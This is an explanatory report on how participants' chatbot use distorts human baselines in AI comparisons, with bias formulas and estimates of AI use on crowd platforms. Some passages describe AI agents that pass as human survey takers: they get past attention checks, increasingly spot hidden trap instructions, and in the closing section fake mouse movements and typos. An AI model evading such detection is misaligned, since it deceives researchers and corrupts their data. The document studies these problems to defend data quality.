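# Human performance baselines when participants may use AI

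## What a human baseline is, and how AI gets into it

A human baseline is the score or completion time of a defined group of people on a task, which researchers compare with an AI system's performance. Claims that a model matches or surpasses people depend on this comparison. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, participants have been able to consult a chatbot while they work, with or without the researchers' permission. A baseline that includes this help no longer measures what people can do by themselves.

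A study of creativity shows how the problem arises. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, compared OpenAI's language model GPT-4 with 151 paid participants recruited through the online research platform Prolific. The participants listed unusual uses for a fork and a rope, imagined the consequences if humans no longer slept or if they walked on their hands, and wrote down ten nouns as unlike one another as possible. Software scored originality by semantic distance, which is how far apart the meanings of words are. GPT-4 scored higher on all three tasks, averaging 84.6 on the noun task compared with 77.0 for the participants.

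The published procedure does not establish that the human score of 77.0 came from people thinking for themselves. Participants answered online, the printed instructions never mention chatbots, and Hubert and colleagues report two attention checks but no check for AI use. The closest thing to a rule against AI was a line in the noun task that told people to think of the words on their own, and its example of what to avoid was looking at nearby objects. Some participants may have pasted in a chatbot's answers, in which case GPT-4 was compared partly with similar software. The averages suggest that long pasted answers were rare, since people used about three words for each use of the fork or rope and GPT-4 used about fifteen. But a list of ten nouns looks much the same whoever wrote it, and the noun task had no time limit.

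### Scores, completion times and answer keys

A human baseline shows how a model's test score compares with people's scores. A model that gets 60% of the questions right could be far better or far worse than most people. For this reason *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading AI benchmarks, gives full marks on this point only to benchmarks that report human performance and explain how their makers measured it, including whether the people were average or expert. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes that people do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, response format and access to external tools. It also proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to report any differences between the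 human test and the AI test. A participant's private use of a chatbot is one such difference, but developers cannot report it if participants do not tell them.

A human baseline is most often a score. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) at labeling tweets and news articles by topic, stance and similar features. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average. This difference, the AI system's score minus the human baseline, is the AI lead.

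An AI's lead over a human baseline depends on the people and the test conditions as well as on the model, and a baseline can be weak for reasons unrelated to AI. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) reexamined data from a well-known comparison between ChatGPT and physicians who answered medical questions on Reddit. The physicians wrote 52 words on average and ChatGPT 211, and some of the physicians' replies were a single curt line. Time limits matter too. In *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task* (Koivisto and Grassini, 2023), 256 people had thirty seconds per object to think of creative uses, and chatbots beat them on average. Carolus, Koch and Feng (2025) repeated the test in *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, giving half of their 100 participants two minutes and instructions that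 valued the number of ideas as well as their quality. Those participants kept up with the chatbots better, but because the time and the instructions changed together, it is unclear which mattered more.

Some baselines are completion times, which researchers use for claims about how long a job an AI system can handle or how much faster it works than a person. A participant who secretly uses a chatbot may not finish sooner. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, timed crowd workers who assigned themes to excerpts from recorded community conversations. In one set of conversations, the workers took 54 seconds per annotation without AI suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them. The assisted workers also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain part of the extra time.

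Human answers can also serve as the answer key. Subjective tasks have no independent record of the right answer, so researchers ask several people and treat the majority view as correct. Schroeder and colleagues had five annotators label each excerpt and counted a label as correct if at least three chose it. They scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rises with correct labels and falls with wrong ones. The same GPT-4 labels averaged 0.47 against a key from people who had worked without suggestions and 0.79 against a key from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The score rose because the second key was closer to GPT-4's labels.

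In that experiment the researchers supplied the suggestions, and every worker on an excerpt saw the same ones. Crowd workers who consult chatbots privately would get more varied advice, so the effect might be smaller. It would probably persist even if they used a different model from the one under test. When Schroeder and colleagues used GPT-4's labels as the answer key, Meta's Llama model scored 0.62, compared with 0.44 against the unaided human key. A human key that drifts towards one model's labels is therefore likely to favour the other model too.

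### Alone, with the web, or with AI

What a baseline measures depends on the tools its participants had. An unaided baseline comes from people who used no generative AI, meaning software that writes text or produces images on request. If they had no other help either, their scores show what people can do alone. A search-only baseline is an unaided baseline whose participants could look things up online, so it shows what people can do with the web. An AI-assisted baseline comes from people who were allowed to use AI and whose use the researchers acknowledge in the result. It shows what people achieve with today's tools.

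Someone who wants to know whether a model has overtaken human ability needs an unaided baseline. An employer whose staff already work with chatbots learns more from an AI-assisted one, because a model can beat people who work alone and still lose to people who use it. An AI-assisted baseline also goes out of date as the tools improve, even if the people stay the same.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an AI-assisted baseline of 420 people from Prolific. The instructions allowed them to search the internet and use AI tools but not to rely exclusively on AI. Each participant chose how much help to use, so the group presumably included people who asked a chatbot about nearly everything and people who never opened one. The score averages their results without showing how many people worked each way, but the instructions are public, so readers can tell that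 it doesn't measure unaided ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* says that people and AI systems should have the same external tools, but this rule alone doesn't settle whether participants should have AI. If the system under test is a chatbot, a participant who has a chatbot as a tool is working with either a competing system or the system itself.

Baseline contamination occurs when participants use AI in a baseline that researchers report, or readers understand, as unaided. It distorts the human score. Many researchers also say "contamination" when test questions leak into a model's training data, which distorts the AI system's score because the model may have memorised the answers.

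### How AI reaches the participants

In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) use the term LLM Pollution for the involvement of large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) in online tasks meant to measure human responses. They divide it into Partial LLM Mediation, Full LLM Delegation and LLM Spillover. Their article offers a framework rather than a measurement, drawing on earlier studies and experience in their own laboratory. They present it as a guide for later testing.

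Partial LLM Mediation occurs when a participant uses a model for some part of the task. People ask chatbots to translate the instructions, improve their wording, suggest ideas or advise them on how to finish quickly and earn the most money. Sometimes the result is obvious, as when Rilla and colleagues received an open-ended answer with the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". Occasional help usually leaves no such trace.

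How much AI help distorts a human baseline depends on what the baseline measures. If a participant uses a chatbot to translate a reasoning problem into her first language, her answers may reflect her reasoning better than they would have without help. But if the task tests writing skill, using the chatbot to polish an essay changes what is being measured. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) cites interviews in which 17 participants in online studies described using models to polish their answers, not to create them. The paper still counts any open-ended answer that a model helped to write as LLM use, because a researcher who sees only the finished text cannot tell a corrected draft from a wholly generated one.

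Full LLM Delegation removes the person almost entirely. A browser agent, a program in which a language model operates a web browser, can read a study page, accept the consent form, fill in the questionnaire and write the open answers while its owner does something else. Rilla and colleagues name OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, the open-source tool Browser-Use and new AI browsers such as Perplexity's Comet. Some agents return control to the owner when they meet a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated programs, then continue. One owner can also run agents in many studies at once. When researchers compare a model with a baseline drawn from such submissions, they are comparing one AI system with another.

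The usual quality controls do little against either practice. Attention checks, such as an instruction to select "disagree" for one item, catch careless people, but Xu and Malkin note that language models pass them, arguably more reliably than people do. In Xu and Malkin's own experiments, agents from Claude, Gemini and Perplexity often identified themselves as AI and refused surveys meant for people, which would make them easy to exclude. But Rilla and colleagues stress that agents are getting better at recognising the hidden instructions that researchers plant to trap them. Both findings could change when the software is updated.

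Participants can also get AI help without asking for it. Search engines such as Google now place AI-written summaries above many of their results, so someone allowed to search the web but not to use a chatbot may follow the rule and still read a model's answer to the question. This resembles partial mediation, except that the participant may not have chosen the help or even noticed it. It weakens search-only baselines in particular. The instruction "web search allowed, AI not allowed" is ambiguous unless the researchers also say what to do about the summaries.

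LLM Spillover covers changes in behaviour that occur even when no model takes part in the study. Rilla and colleagues describe three forms. In anticipatory spillover, people expect a model to be present and adjust their behaviour. For example, a player in a strategic game may cooperate less if they suspect that the other player is a chatbot. Residual spillover is the effect of earlier AI use in other settings. Rilla and colleagues cite an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which brief exposure to a language model reduced the diversity of people's ideas and hindered their later performance without help. Normative spillover is the gradual acceptance of AI use as ordinary, which makes participants more likely to open a chatbot without feeling that anything is wrong.

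Residual spillover, the lasting effect of past AI use on unaided skill, matters most for tests where researchers have successfully barred AI. A supervised room with no internet connection keeps chatbots out, but a programmer tested there may have spent the past two years letting a model write her routine code. If her unaided skill has declined, her score accurately measures what she can do alone today but is a poor guide to what programmers could do in 2021. Participants who use AI during a test often raise the baseline, while earlier reliance on AI can lower it, so AI's measured lead over humans can be too small or too large.

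Precautions can also work against each other. A stern warning about AI may discourage a participant from delegating the task, but Rilla and colleagues point out that it may also make other participants think of AI and so increase anticipatory spillover.

### Breaking a rule and spoiling a measurement

Many of the crowd workers whom researchers have counted as using AI had broken no rule, though discussions of the subject easily slip into the language of cheating. In one experiment in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), 168 workers on Prolific summarised scientific abstracts, a task that is laborious for people and easy for a language model. The researchers deliberately gave them no instruction about AI. A worker who used ChatGPT was using a tool that nobody had forbidden, but her summary would still be useless as a sample of unaided human writing.

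The validity of a baseline therefore depends on whether AI help changed the quantity it claims to report, not on whether participants meant well or followed the rules. A participant who ignores a ban on AI to check the meaning of one English word barely changes the result. Rilla and colleagues ask at what point AI-assisted behaviour stops being pollution and becomes part of normal human behaviour. For a baseline, the answer depends on its label. The same chatbot-assisted summary would contaminate a baseline labelled unaided but belong in one labelled AI-assisted.

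Many researchers now state a rule on AI use. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 200 people, the researchers told participants to answer in their own words without ChatGPT or other writing assistants, and turned on Prolific's automated detector for AI-written text. Such a rule makes the intended baseline clear, though participants may break it and detectors may not catch those who do.

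Enforcement can also introduce error. *Are You Human?* (2024) compared people and language models on puzzles designed to tell them apart. The researchers rejected some participants' submissions for AI assistance, on the grounds that they answered in complete sentences, as language models do. Some of these participants may simply write that way. Removing everyone who resembles a model from the human group creates a selection effect, a bias that arises because the people removed differ from those who remain, and this makes people and models look more different than they are.

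## How AI use by participants shifts the measured gap

When some participants in a human baseline use AI, the published score is a weighted average of the scores of people who worked alone and people who used AI. The size and direction of the resulting error follow from this average. The derivation below is original to this report, and its numbers are illustrative.

### A formula for the bias

Let H be the mean score that participants would get without AI, and HA the mean score of participants who use it (HA is a single symbol, not a product). Let A be the score of the AI system under test. The contamination share, c, is the fraction of participants who used AI. The fraction 1 − c worked alone and averaged H, while the fraction c averaged HA, so the researchers record a baseline of

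(1 − c)H + c·HA = H + c(HA − H)

Subtracting this baseline from A gives the measured AI lead:

measured lead = (A − H) − c(HA − H)

A − H is the lead over unaided people, which the researchers wanted to know. The error, c(HA − H), is the share of participants who used AI multiplied by the change that AI made to their scores. The measured lead is too small if AI raised their scores and too large if AI lowered them.

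If unaided people average 60 and the AI system scores 80, the system's true lead is 20 points. If 30% of participants paste in the same system's answers, they score 80 too. The baseline becomes 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 = 66, and the measured lead falls to 14. Copying makes HA equal to A, which reduces the formula to (1 − c)(A − H). The lead shrinks in proportion to c, reaches zero only if everybody copies, and never turns negative. A reader who knows that c is 0.3 can recover the true lead by dividing 14 by 0.7.

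The AI system appears to lose only if c is larger than (A − H)/(HA − H). Since c cannot exceed 1, this can happen only if assisted people score higher than the AI alone. If assisted people average 90, the threshold is two thirds. At c = 0.8, the baseline is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 90 = 84, so an AI system that scores 80 appears to trail by 4 points, although it leads unaided people by 20.

Assisted people might average 90 because they add their own judgement to the system's answers, or because they copy a better model than the one under test. A small model that scores 80 could trail people who only pasted answers from a stronger chatbot. Copying can therefore reverse the tested model's lead whenever the copied model is better.

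The baseline also depends on who uses AI. The formula assumes that, without AI, its users would have scored the same as everyone else. But the 30% who copy might have averaged 50 alone while the rest average 64.3, which still gives an unaided mean of 60. The baseline would then rise to 69, because the copiers gain 30 points each. Researchers who detected and deleted every copier would get 64.3 instead of 60, because the remaining participants were stronger to begin with.

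The same arithmetic applies to uplift trials, which are randomised experiments that compare people given AI with people denied it. If some people in the second group use AI anyway and it helps them, the measured benefit shrinks. In timed comparisons between people and an AI system, the system's apparent speed advantage shrinks if AI helps people finish sooner.

### Do assisted people beat the AI alone?

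*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23.

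The average of −0.23 combines two different results. The human-AI combination beat both people alone and the AI alone by 0.46 on tasks where people were better than the AI, but it fell 0.54 short of the AI alone where the AI was better. Claims of AI superiority concern the second kind of task, where the combination typically scores between people alone and the AI alone. If baseline participants used AI on these tasks, the AI's measured lead would then shrink but not reverse.

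Two tasks from one set of experiments in the review show the difference. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was 73% accurate, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. If 30% of a baseline group had used the AI, their average would have been 59.2%, cutting the AI's lead from 18 points to 13.8. If all of them had used it, the lead would have been 4 points. At classifying images of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people reached 81% alone and 90% with the AI. If 30% of that baseline group had used the AI, people's measured advantage would have grown from 8 points to 10.7. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

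The same researchers updated the review in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read papers on generative AI and extract 1,955 effect sizes from 420 of them. People with AI outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 below the better of people alone and AI alone, or 0.20 below once the researchers removed outlying experiments. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so extraction errors remain possible. The pattern matches the 2024 review, though the two sets of studies barely overlap.

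Neither review measured people who used AI secretly. The researchers supplied the AI, and in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after seeing its output. By contrast, a participant who secretly uses AI in a baseline study chooses the chatbot, decides when to use it and may not think about the answer at all. When the AI outperforms the participant, copying all of its answers will often produce a higher score than weighing each suggestion.

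*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and their first answer was wrong, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. The reported gaps imply that advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 points when it was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when it was wrong. Since the AI was right 77% of the time, the average gain was about 3 points. At c = 0.3, a gain of 3 points would shift a baseline by less than one point, compared with six in the copying example.

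People can beat the AI alone if they know when to overrule it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) had raters check whether statements were factually correct, and they were more accurate than the model only where its confidence was low. A system that sends only those cases to people can therefore outperform the model. A participant could do the same with a chatbot, but only if its uncertainty were visible. The 2024 review also suggests that people using AI are more likely to beat the AI alone in open-ended work such as writing or design. On those tasks, people and AI together beat the better of the two working alone by 0.19, but the difference was not statistically significant.

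### When the lead looks too large

AI help can also lower people's scores, which could happen if a poor model misleads them or if having a chatbot makes them careless. If the 30% who use a chatbot average 50 instead of 60, the baseline falls to 57 and the AI's lead grows from 20 points to 23.

The figures from Berger and colleagues give a rough idea of how inaccurate the AI's advice must be to lower the average. If correct advice adds 5.5 points and wrong advice subtracts 5.3, the two effects cancel when the advice is right about 49% of the time. This assumes that the effects stay the same as the AI gets worse, which may be false, since people who notice many errors may stop following its advice.

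Bad AI advice sometimes has little effect on scores. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), participants answered trip-planning problems and then received misleading AI advice. Their average score fell only from 0.473 to 0.457. Final scores ranged from 0.209 to 0.721 across the six versions of the experiment, but most of those differences were already there in the first answers. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, and someone who opens a chatbot before thinking may be easier to mislead.

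The evidence on carelessness is also mixed. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 185 people solved 12 problems with AI and then took a test without it, while 120 people had no AI throughout. On the test, the first group solved 57% of the problems, a smaller share than the second group, and skipped more. A baseline could be lower for the same reason if participants relied on a chatbot for the early questions and then lost access to it. But the researchers had excluded people who failed basic fraction problems, and weak participants in the AI group could have passed that check with AI help, so some of the gap may reflect who remained in each group.

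Earlier AI use can also improve people's later performance without AI. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people who had AI help only during training later averaged 0.710 accuracy without it, compared with 0.678 for people who never had AI.

### Top scores and spread

Some claims compare an AI system with the top tenth of people, and AI use by participants can shift that benchmark much more than it shifts the average. Suppose unaided scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The top tenth then begins at 72.8, so an AI system that scores 80 beats the cut-off by 7.2 points. If one participant in ten, chosen at random, pastes in AI answers that score 80, the mean rises by only 2 points, to 62. But these participants fill most of the top tenth, so the cut-off rises to 80 and the AI system's lead over it disappears.

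If the copied model scores only 65, the mean rises slightly, to 60.5, and becomes harder to beat. The top-tenth cut-off falls to 72.2 and becomes easier to beat, because a few people who would have done very well alone now score 65.

Contamination also changes how widely scores vary. Rilla and colleagues point out that AI-generated answers vary less than human ones, which can hide differences between people. But a group that mixes copiers and unaided people can vary more than either would alone. In the example with c = 0.3, if every copier scores 80, the standard deviation rises from 10 to 12.4. Many studies divide the lead by the standard deviation to compare results across tests. This standardised lead falls from 2.0 to about 1.1, which is proportionally more than the raw lead falls, from 20 to 14.

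### Crowd averages

Forecasting studies often use a crowd's average or median answer as the baseline. Averaging works because individual errors partly cancel, but they cancel less when people make the same mistakes.

Suppose each of n people has an error with variance s², and the errors of any two people have correlation r. The variance of their average contains n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of r·s², all divided by n². This simplifies to

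s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

With ten people and s = 1, the variance is 0.19 when r is 0.1 and 0.55 when r is 0.5. Adding more people barely reduces the variance at r = 0.5, where even a very large crowd has a variance of about 0.5. If everyone consults similar chatbots, r is likely to rise.

The crowd can therefore get worse while each member improves. Suppose AI advice cuts each person's error variance from 1 to 0.8 but raises r from 0.1 to 0.5. The variance of the ten-person average becomes 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44, more than twice the original 0.19. The formula also leaves out errors that everyone makes in the same direction, such as overestimating the chance of unusual events, and averaging cannot remove them.

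Different chatbots tend to make similar mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro cites earlier estimates of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of the models' correlation comes from the measure itself, which subtracts the same outcome from every model's forecast on a question. For example, two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. The human figures may have been calculated differently, so the real gap between models and humans could be smaller.

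Partial contamination has a modest effect even with a correlation of 0.77. If 30% of a crowd copies such models, only about 9% of pairs are two copiers. If the remaining pairs have a correlation of 0.1, the average r is 0.16 and the ten-person variance is 0.24, compared with 0.19 without copying. About 77% of the crowd would have to copy for r to reach 0.5.

Spiro also looked for signs that chatbots had influenced the Metaculus crowd, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. Crowd forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but movement towards the correct outcome explained most of the shift. The remaining effect was not statistically significant, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so chatbots may still have had some influence.

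An experiment in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) tested the crowd effect more directly. The 991 participants forecast six quantities, such as a stock index and the number of flights in operation. Some had a GPT-4 assistant with instructions for good forecasting, and others had one told to be overconfident and ignore base rates, the usual frequency of similar events. The control group was not strictly unaided, because it had a weaker chatbot that was told not to give forecasts.

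Both GPT-4 assistants reduced individual error. The biased assistant also improved the crowd's median forecasts across all six questions, contrary to the researchers' prediction. One question, about Bitcoin's computing power, had answers with enormous errors. Without it, the biased assistant still cut average individual error from 0.67 to 0.47 but raised the error of the crowd's median from 0.15 to 0.28. The formula predicts this pattern, but the researchers removed the question after seeing the data and described the evidence on crowds as unclear. The better assistant reduced both kinds of error.

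AI advice can make people's mistakes less alike. In *Tool and Trainer?*, people who had AI during the diagnosis task shared fewer errors than people without it, and combining their answers brought a larger gain. Perhaps the AI corrected mistakes that most people would otherwise have shared. Shared advice harms a crowd only if it adds more shared mistakes than it removes.

A crowd baseline also depends on how many people answer each question. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) included older human data with no record of whether people had used AI, and the study's system labelled it all as unassisted. On one test, this gave the unassisted group about 7.3 answers per question, compared with about 3.2 in the assisted groups. Larger groups vote more accurately, so unassisted people appeared to do better than assisted people until the researchers excluded the older data.

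### Human answers as the key

Contamination has the opposite effect when human answers serve as the answer key, because it raises the AI system's score. Suppose a model agrees with 75% of unaided labels and 95% of labels that people made with AI. If 40% of the key comes from people who used AI, the same weighted average puts the model's measured agreement at 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 95 = 83%. That is 8 points higher than with an uncontaminated key, even though the model is the same.

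The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues shows that this difference can be large. The share of GPT-4's labels that most of an excerpt's annotators also chose was 40% without AI suggestions and between 81% and 87% when annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions. The share that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. Researchers usually treat agreement among annotators as evidence of a reliable answer key, but here much of it came from people seeing the same suggestions.

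A majority vote offers some protection when few people use AI. If each annotator has a 20% chance of using it, three or more out of five do so on about 6% of items. At 40%, that rises to 32%. The protection is weaker than this because two people who paste in the same label need only one unaided person to agree with them to form a majority.

In some studies the same crowd provides both the answer key and the human baseline. Suppose two unaided people agree on 70% of items, while AI-made labels, including the model's, match unaided labels 75% of the time and one another 95% of the time. With no AI use, the model leads by 5 points. If 40% of participants use AI (c = 0.4), average agreement between two participants rises to 76.4% and the model's agreement with participants rises to 83%, so its lead grows to 6.6 points. If everyone uses AI, both figures reach 95% and the lead disappears.

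### Is a contaminated baseline conservative?

Researchers whose model beats a possibly contaminated baseline have an obvious defence: if people had AI help and still lost, the model's lead over unaided people must be even larger. The formula supports this argument, but only under certain conditions:

- AI help must have raised the scores of the people who used it, on that task and with the chatbots they chose.
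- The human answers must be a baseline and not the answer key.
- The baseline must be the average of individual scores. Crowd averages and top-tenth scores can move in the other direction.
- The claim must be that the AI system is ahead of people. Contamination makes it easier to conclude that people are still ahead.
- The researchers must not have removed strong participants by mistake while screening for AI use.
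- If the claim is about what people could do before chatbots, earlier reliance on AI must not have weakened the participants' unaided skills.

The two reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues support the first condition on average, but results varied widely between experiments. In the 2026 review, reported gains were larger in smaller experiments, so the average gain of 0.53 may be too high. The condition is therefore a reasonable starting assumption for many tasks, but researchers should check it for their own task.

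If the experts in a baseline use AI, the model being tested can look weaker relative to unaided experts than it is. A developer could then wrongly report that the model has not reached expert level in a dangerous field such as virology.

Even when all the conditions hold, the measured lead is a lower limit on the true lead over unaided people. GPT-4 led the participants by 7.6 points on the noun task in the study by Hubert and colleagues. If 30% of those participants had pasted in answers as good as GPT-4's, the true lead would have been about 10.9 points. If they had instead used a chatbot that produced worse lists than their own, the true lead would have been smaller than 7.6 points. Readers cannot tell from the published study whether either happened.

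Human baselines may often lack a record of who used AI and how, and without one, readers cannot check whether a model's measured lead over humans is conservative. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to support many claims of "super-human" performance.

| Comparison | Direction of bias | Condition |
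|---|---|---|
| AI against average score | Lead too small, but not reversed | Participants copy the tested model, and it beats unaided people |
| AI against average score | Lead too small, possibly reversed | Assisted people beat the AI alone; reversal needs c above (A − H)/(HA − H) |
| AI against average score | Lead too large | AI help lowers participants' scores |
| AI against top tenth | Lead too small, often by more than against the average | Copied answers score above the top-tenth cut-off |
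| AI against top tenth | Lead slightly too large | Copied answers score below the cut-off and replace some strong answers |
| AI against crowd average | Lead too large | Shared advice adds more common error than it removes from individuals |
| AI against human answer key | AI score too high | AI-made answers match the model more often than unaided answers do |
| AI against human completion time | Speed advantage too small | AI help lets participants finish sooner |
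| People with AI against people denied it | Benefit of AI too small | Some people denied AI use it, and it helps them |
| Claim that people still beat AI | Human advantage too large | AI help raises participants' scores |

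## How many online participants use chatbots, and whether they can be stopped

To correct a human baseline for AI use, a researcher needs to know c, the share of participants who used AI. Almost all available measurements are of crowd workers. They range from 6% to more than 80%, largely because the studies used different platforms, tasks and ways of detecting AI.

### The 2023 measurements

The earliest estimates come from a group at EPFL, a Swiss technical university. For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) a dollar each to summarize a medical abstract of about 2,000 characters in about 100 words. Crowd workers had done a similar task for a 2019 study, so the researchers already had summaries written before chatbots were available.

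The researchers collected 48 new summaries from 44 workers around 1 June 2023 and kept 46 after removing duplicates. Code on the task page logged every keystroke, including copying and pasting. To identify which summaries came from ChatGPT, they trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. They trained it on the human texts from the 2019 study and 320 summaries they had generated with ChatGPT, using the workers' own instructions as the prompt. The classifier correctly labelled 99% of the examples held back from training. GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, detected only six out of ten ChatGPT summaries.

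The classifier assigns each summary a probability of being AI-made. It labelled 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as AI-made with a cut-off of 50%, and 15 (33%) with a cut-off of 98%. These two results are the source of the widely quoted estimate that 33–46% of crowd workers used AI. That range reflects only the choice of cut-off. The uncertainty from the small sample is larger, with 95% confidence intervals of 20–45% for the lower figure and 31–61% for the higher one.

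Keystroke logs provided a separate check on the classifier, which saw only the finished text. Five workers typed their whole summary, and the classifier labelled all five as human at the strict cut-off. The other 41 summaries involved pasting, but many workers had pasted passages from the abstract. Veselovsky and colleagues therefore measured the longest passage that each pasted summary shared with its abstract. In 13 cases that passage was less than a tenth of the abstract's length, so the pasted text had evidently come from somewhere else. The classifier labelled 10 of those 13 summaries as AI-made.

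About a month later, the EPFL group and researchers from Prolific and Microsoft repeated the task on Prolific. The published version of *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* covers 161 workers (the preprint had 168). The classifier labelled 33.3% of their summaries as AI-made, and two other ways of combining its probabilities gave 35.2% and 35.4%. It labelled 55% of summaries as AI-made among workers who had pasted text and 9% among those who had not.

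The EPFL estimates are a guide to chatbot use on tedious, text-only tasks that have no rule about AI. The researchers expected the numbers to go out of date quickly.

### Estimates from 2024 to 2026

More recent figures vary much more. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin gave American crowd workers a five-minute survey about drones and privacy, with multiple-choice and open questions. They suspected AI use if a participant had copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, had pasted something for every open question, or had admitted to using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on MTurk, although both groups had the same pay and entry requirements.

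The MTurk figure may not represent typical MTurk workers. About 41% of those participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, so some of them may have been working together or running several accounts. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Leib Litman describes an international trade in survey accounts and argues that many apparent bots are people abroad who speak little English and want the fee. Some of these people may well use chatbots, but their answers would be a poor baseline even without them.

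Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried to estimate how often AI agents, rather than people, complete surveys. They gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, to commercial AI agents and to participants from seven online platforms, then kept the five tests that the agents often failed and people rarely did. In the in-person group, 2.4% failed at least one of these five tests, compared with 6.0% on Prolific, 8.6% on Verasight, 10.8% on CloudResearch's Connect, 11.8% on Cint, 14.3% on Clickworker, 19.6% on Qualtrics panels and 41.0% on MTurk.

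*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34.3% of respondents said they had used AI to answer open-ended survey questions. Rilla and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that participants routinely use chatbots in studies. Someone who has used AI on one survey may have answered another without it, so 34.3% is not an estimate of c for any one study.

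In a pilot study that Rilla and colleagues ran on Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. One passage of their preprint gives 45% as the upper end of the share of submissions that were evidently AI-mediated, but the published version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), describes it as the share who copied or pasted. The figure is therefore at best an upper limit on AI use. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 30.7% of participants copied or pasted something at least once, including many whom the researchers had no reason to suspect.

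| Study | Participants | Task | Evidence of AI use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | MTurk, June 2023 | Summarise a medical abstract | Trained classifier | 33–46% |
| *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* | Prolific, July 2023 | Summarise a medical abstract | Trained classifier | 33–35% |
| Rilla and colleagues | Prolific, pilot study | Open question | Any copying or pasting | 45% |
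| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, mid-2025 | Five-minute opinion survey | Paste logs and self-report | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | MTurk, mid-2025 | Five-minute opinion survey | Paste logs and self-report | 83.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Prolific, published 2026 | Survey with built-in tests | Failed at least one of five tests | 6.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | MTurk, published 2026 | Survey with built-in tests | Failed at least one of five tests | 41.0% |

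The Prolific rows put chatbot use at a third in 2023 and 6% in 2026, but these figures aren't directly comparable. The task changed from summarising a medical paper to giving opinions, and Zhang and colleagues point out that their tests may miss people who use a chatbot to improve their own answers. The difference between Prolific and MTurk is more reliable, because two studies each ran the same survey on both platforms and found a large gap. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues.

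The summarisation studies are probably the closer comparison for most AI benchmarks. Baseline participants typically face difficult questions with right answers and often earn a bonus for accuracy, so they have a stronger reason to use a chatbot than people asked for their opinion about drones.

### Agents that take the whole survey

Westwood built an agent that completes whole surveys by itself. One part of the program reads the survey page, transcribes any audio and describes any images. OpenAI's o4-mini model then chooses an answer based on the earlier answers and an invented person's age, education, income and other details. The program enters the answer with humanlike mouse movements and reading times, and it types open answers one key at a time, with typos and corrections. It uses the same prompt of about 500 words for every kind of question.

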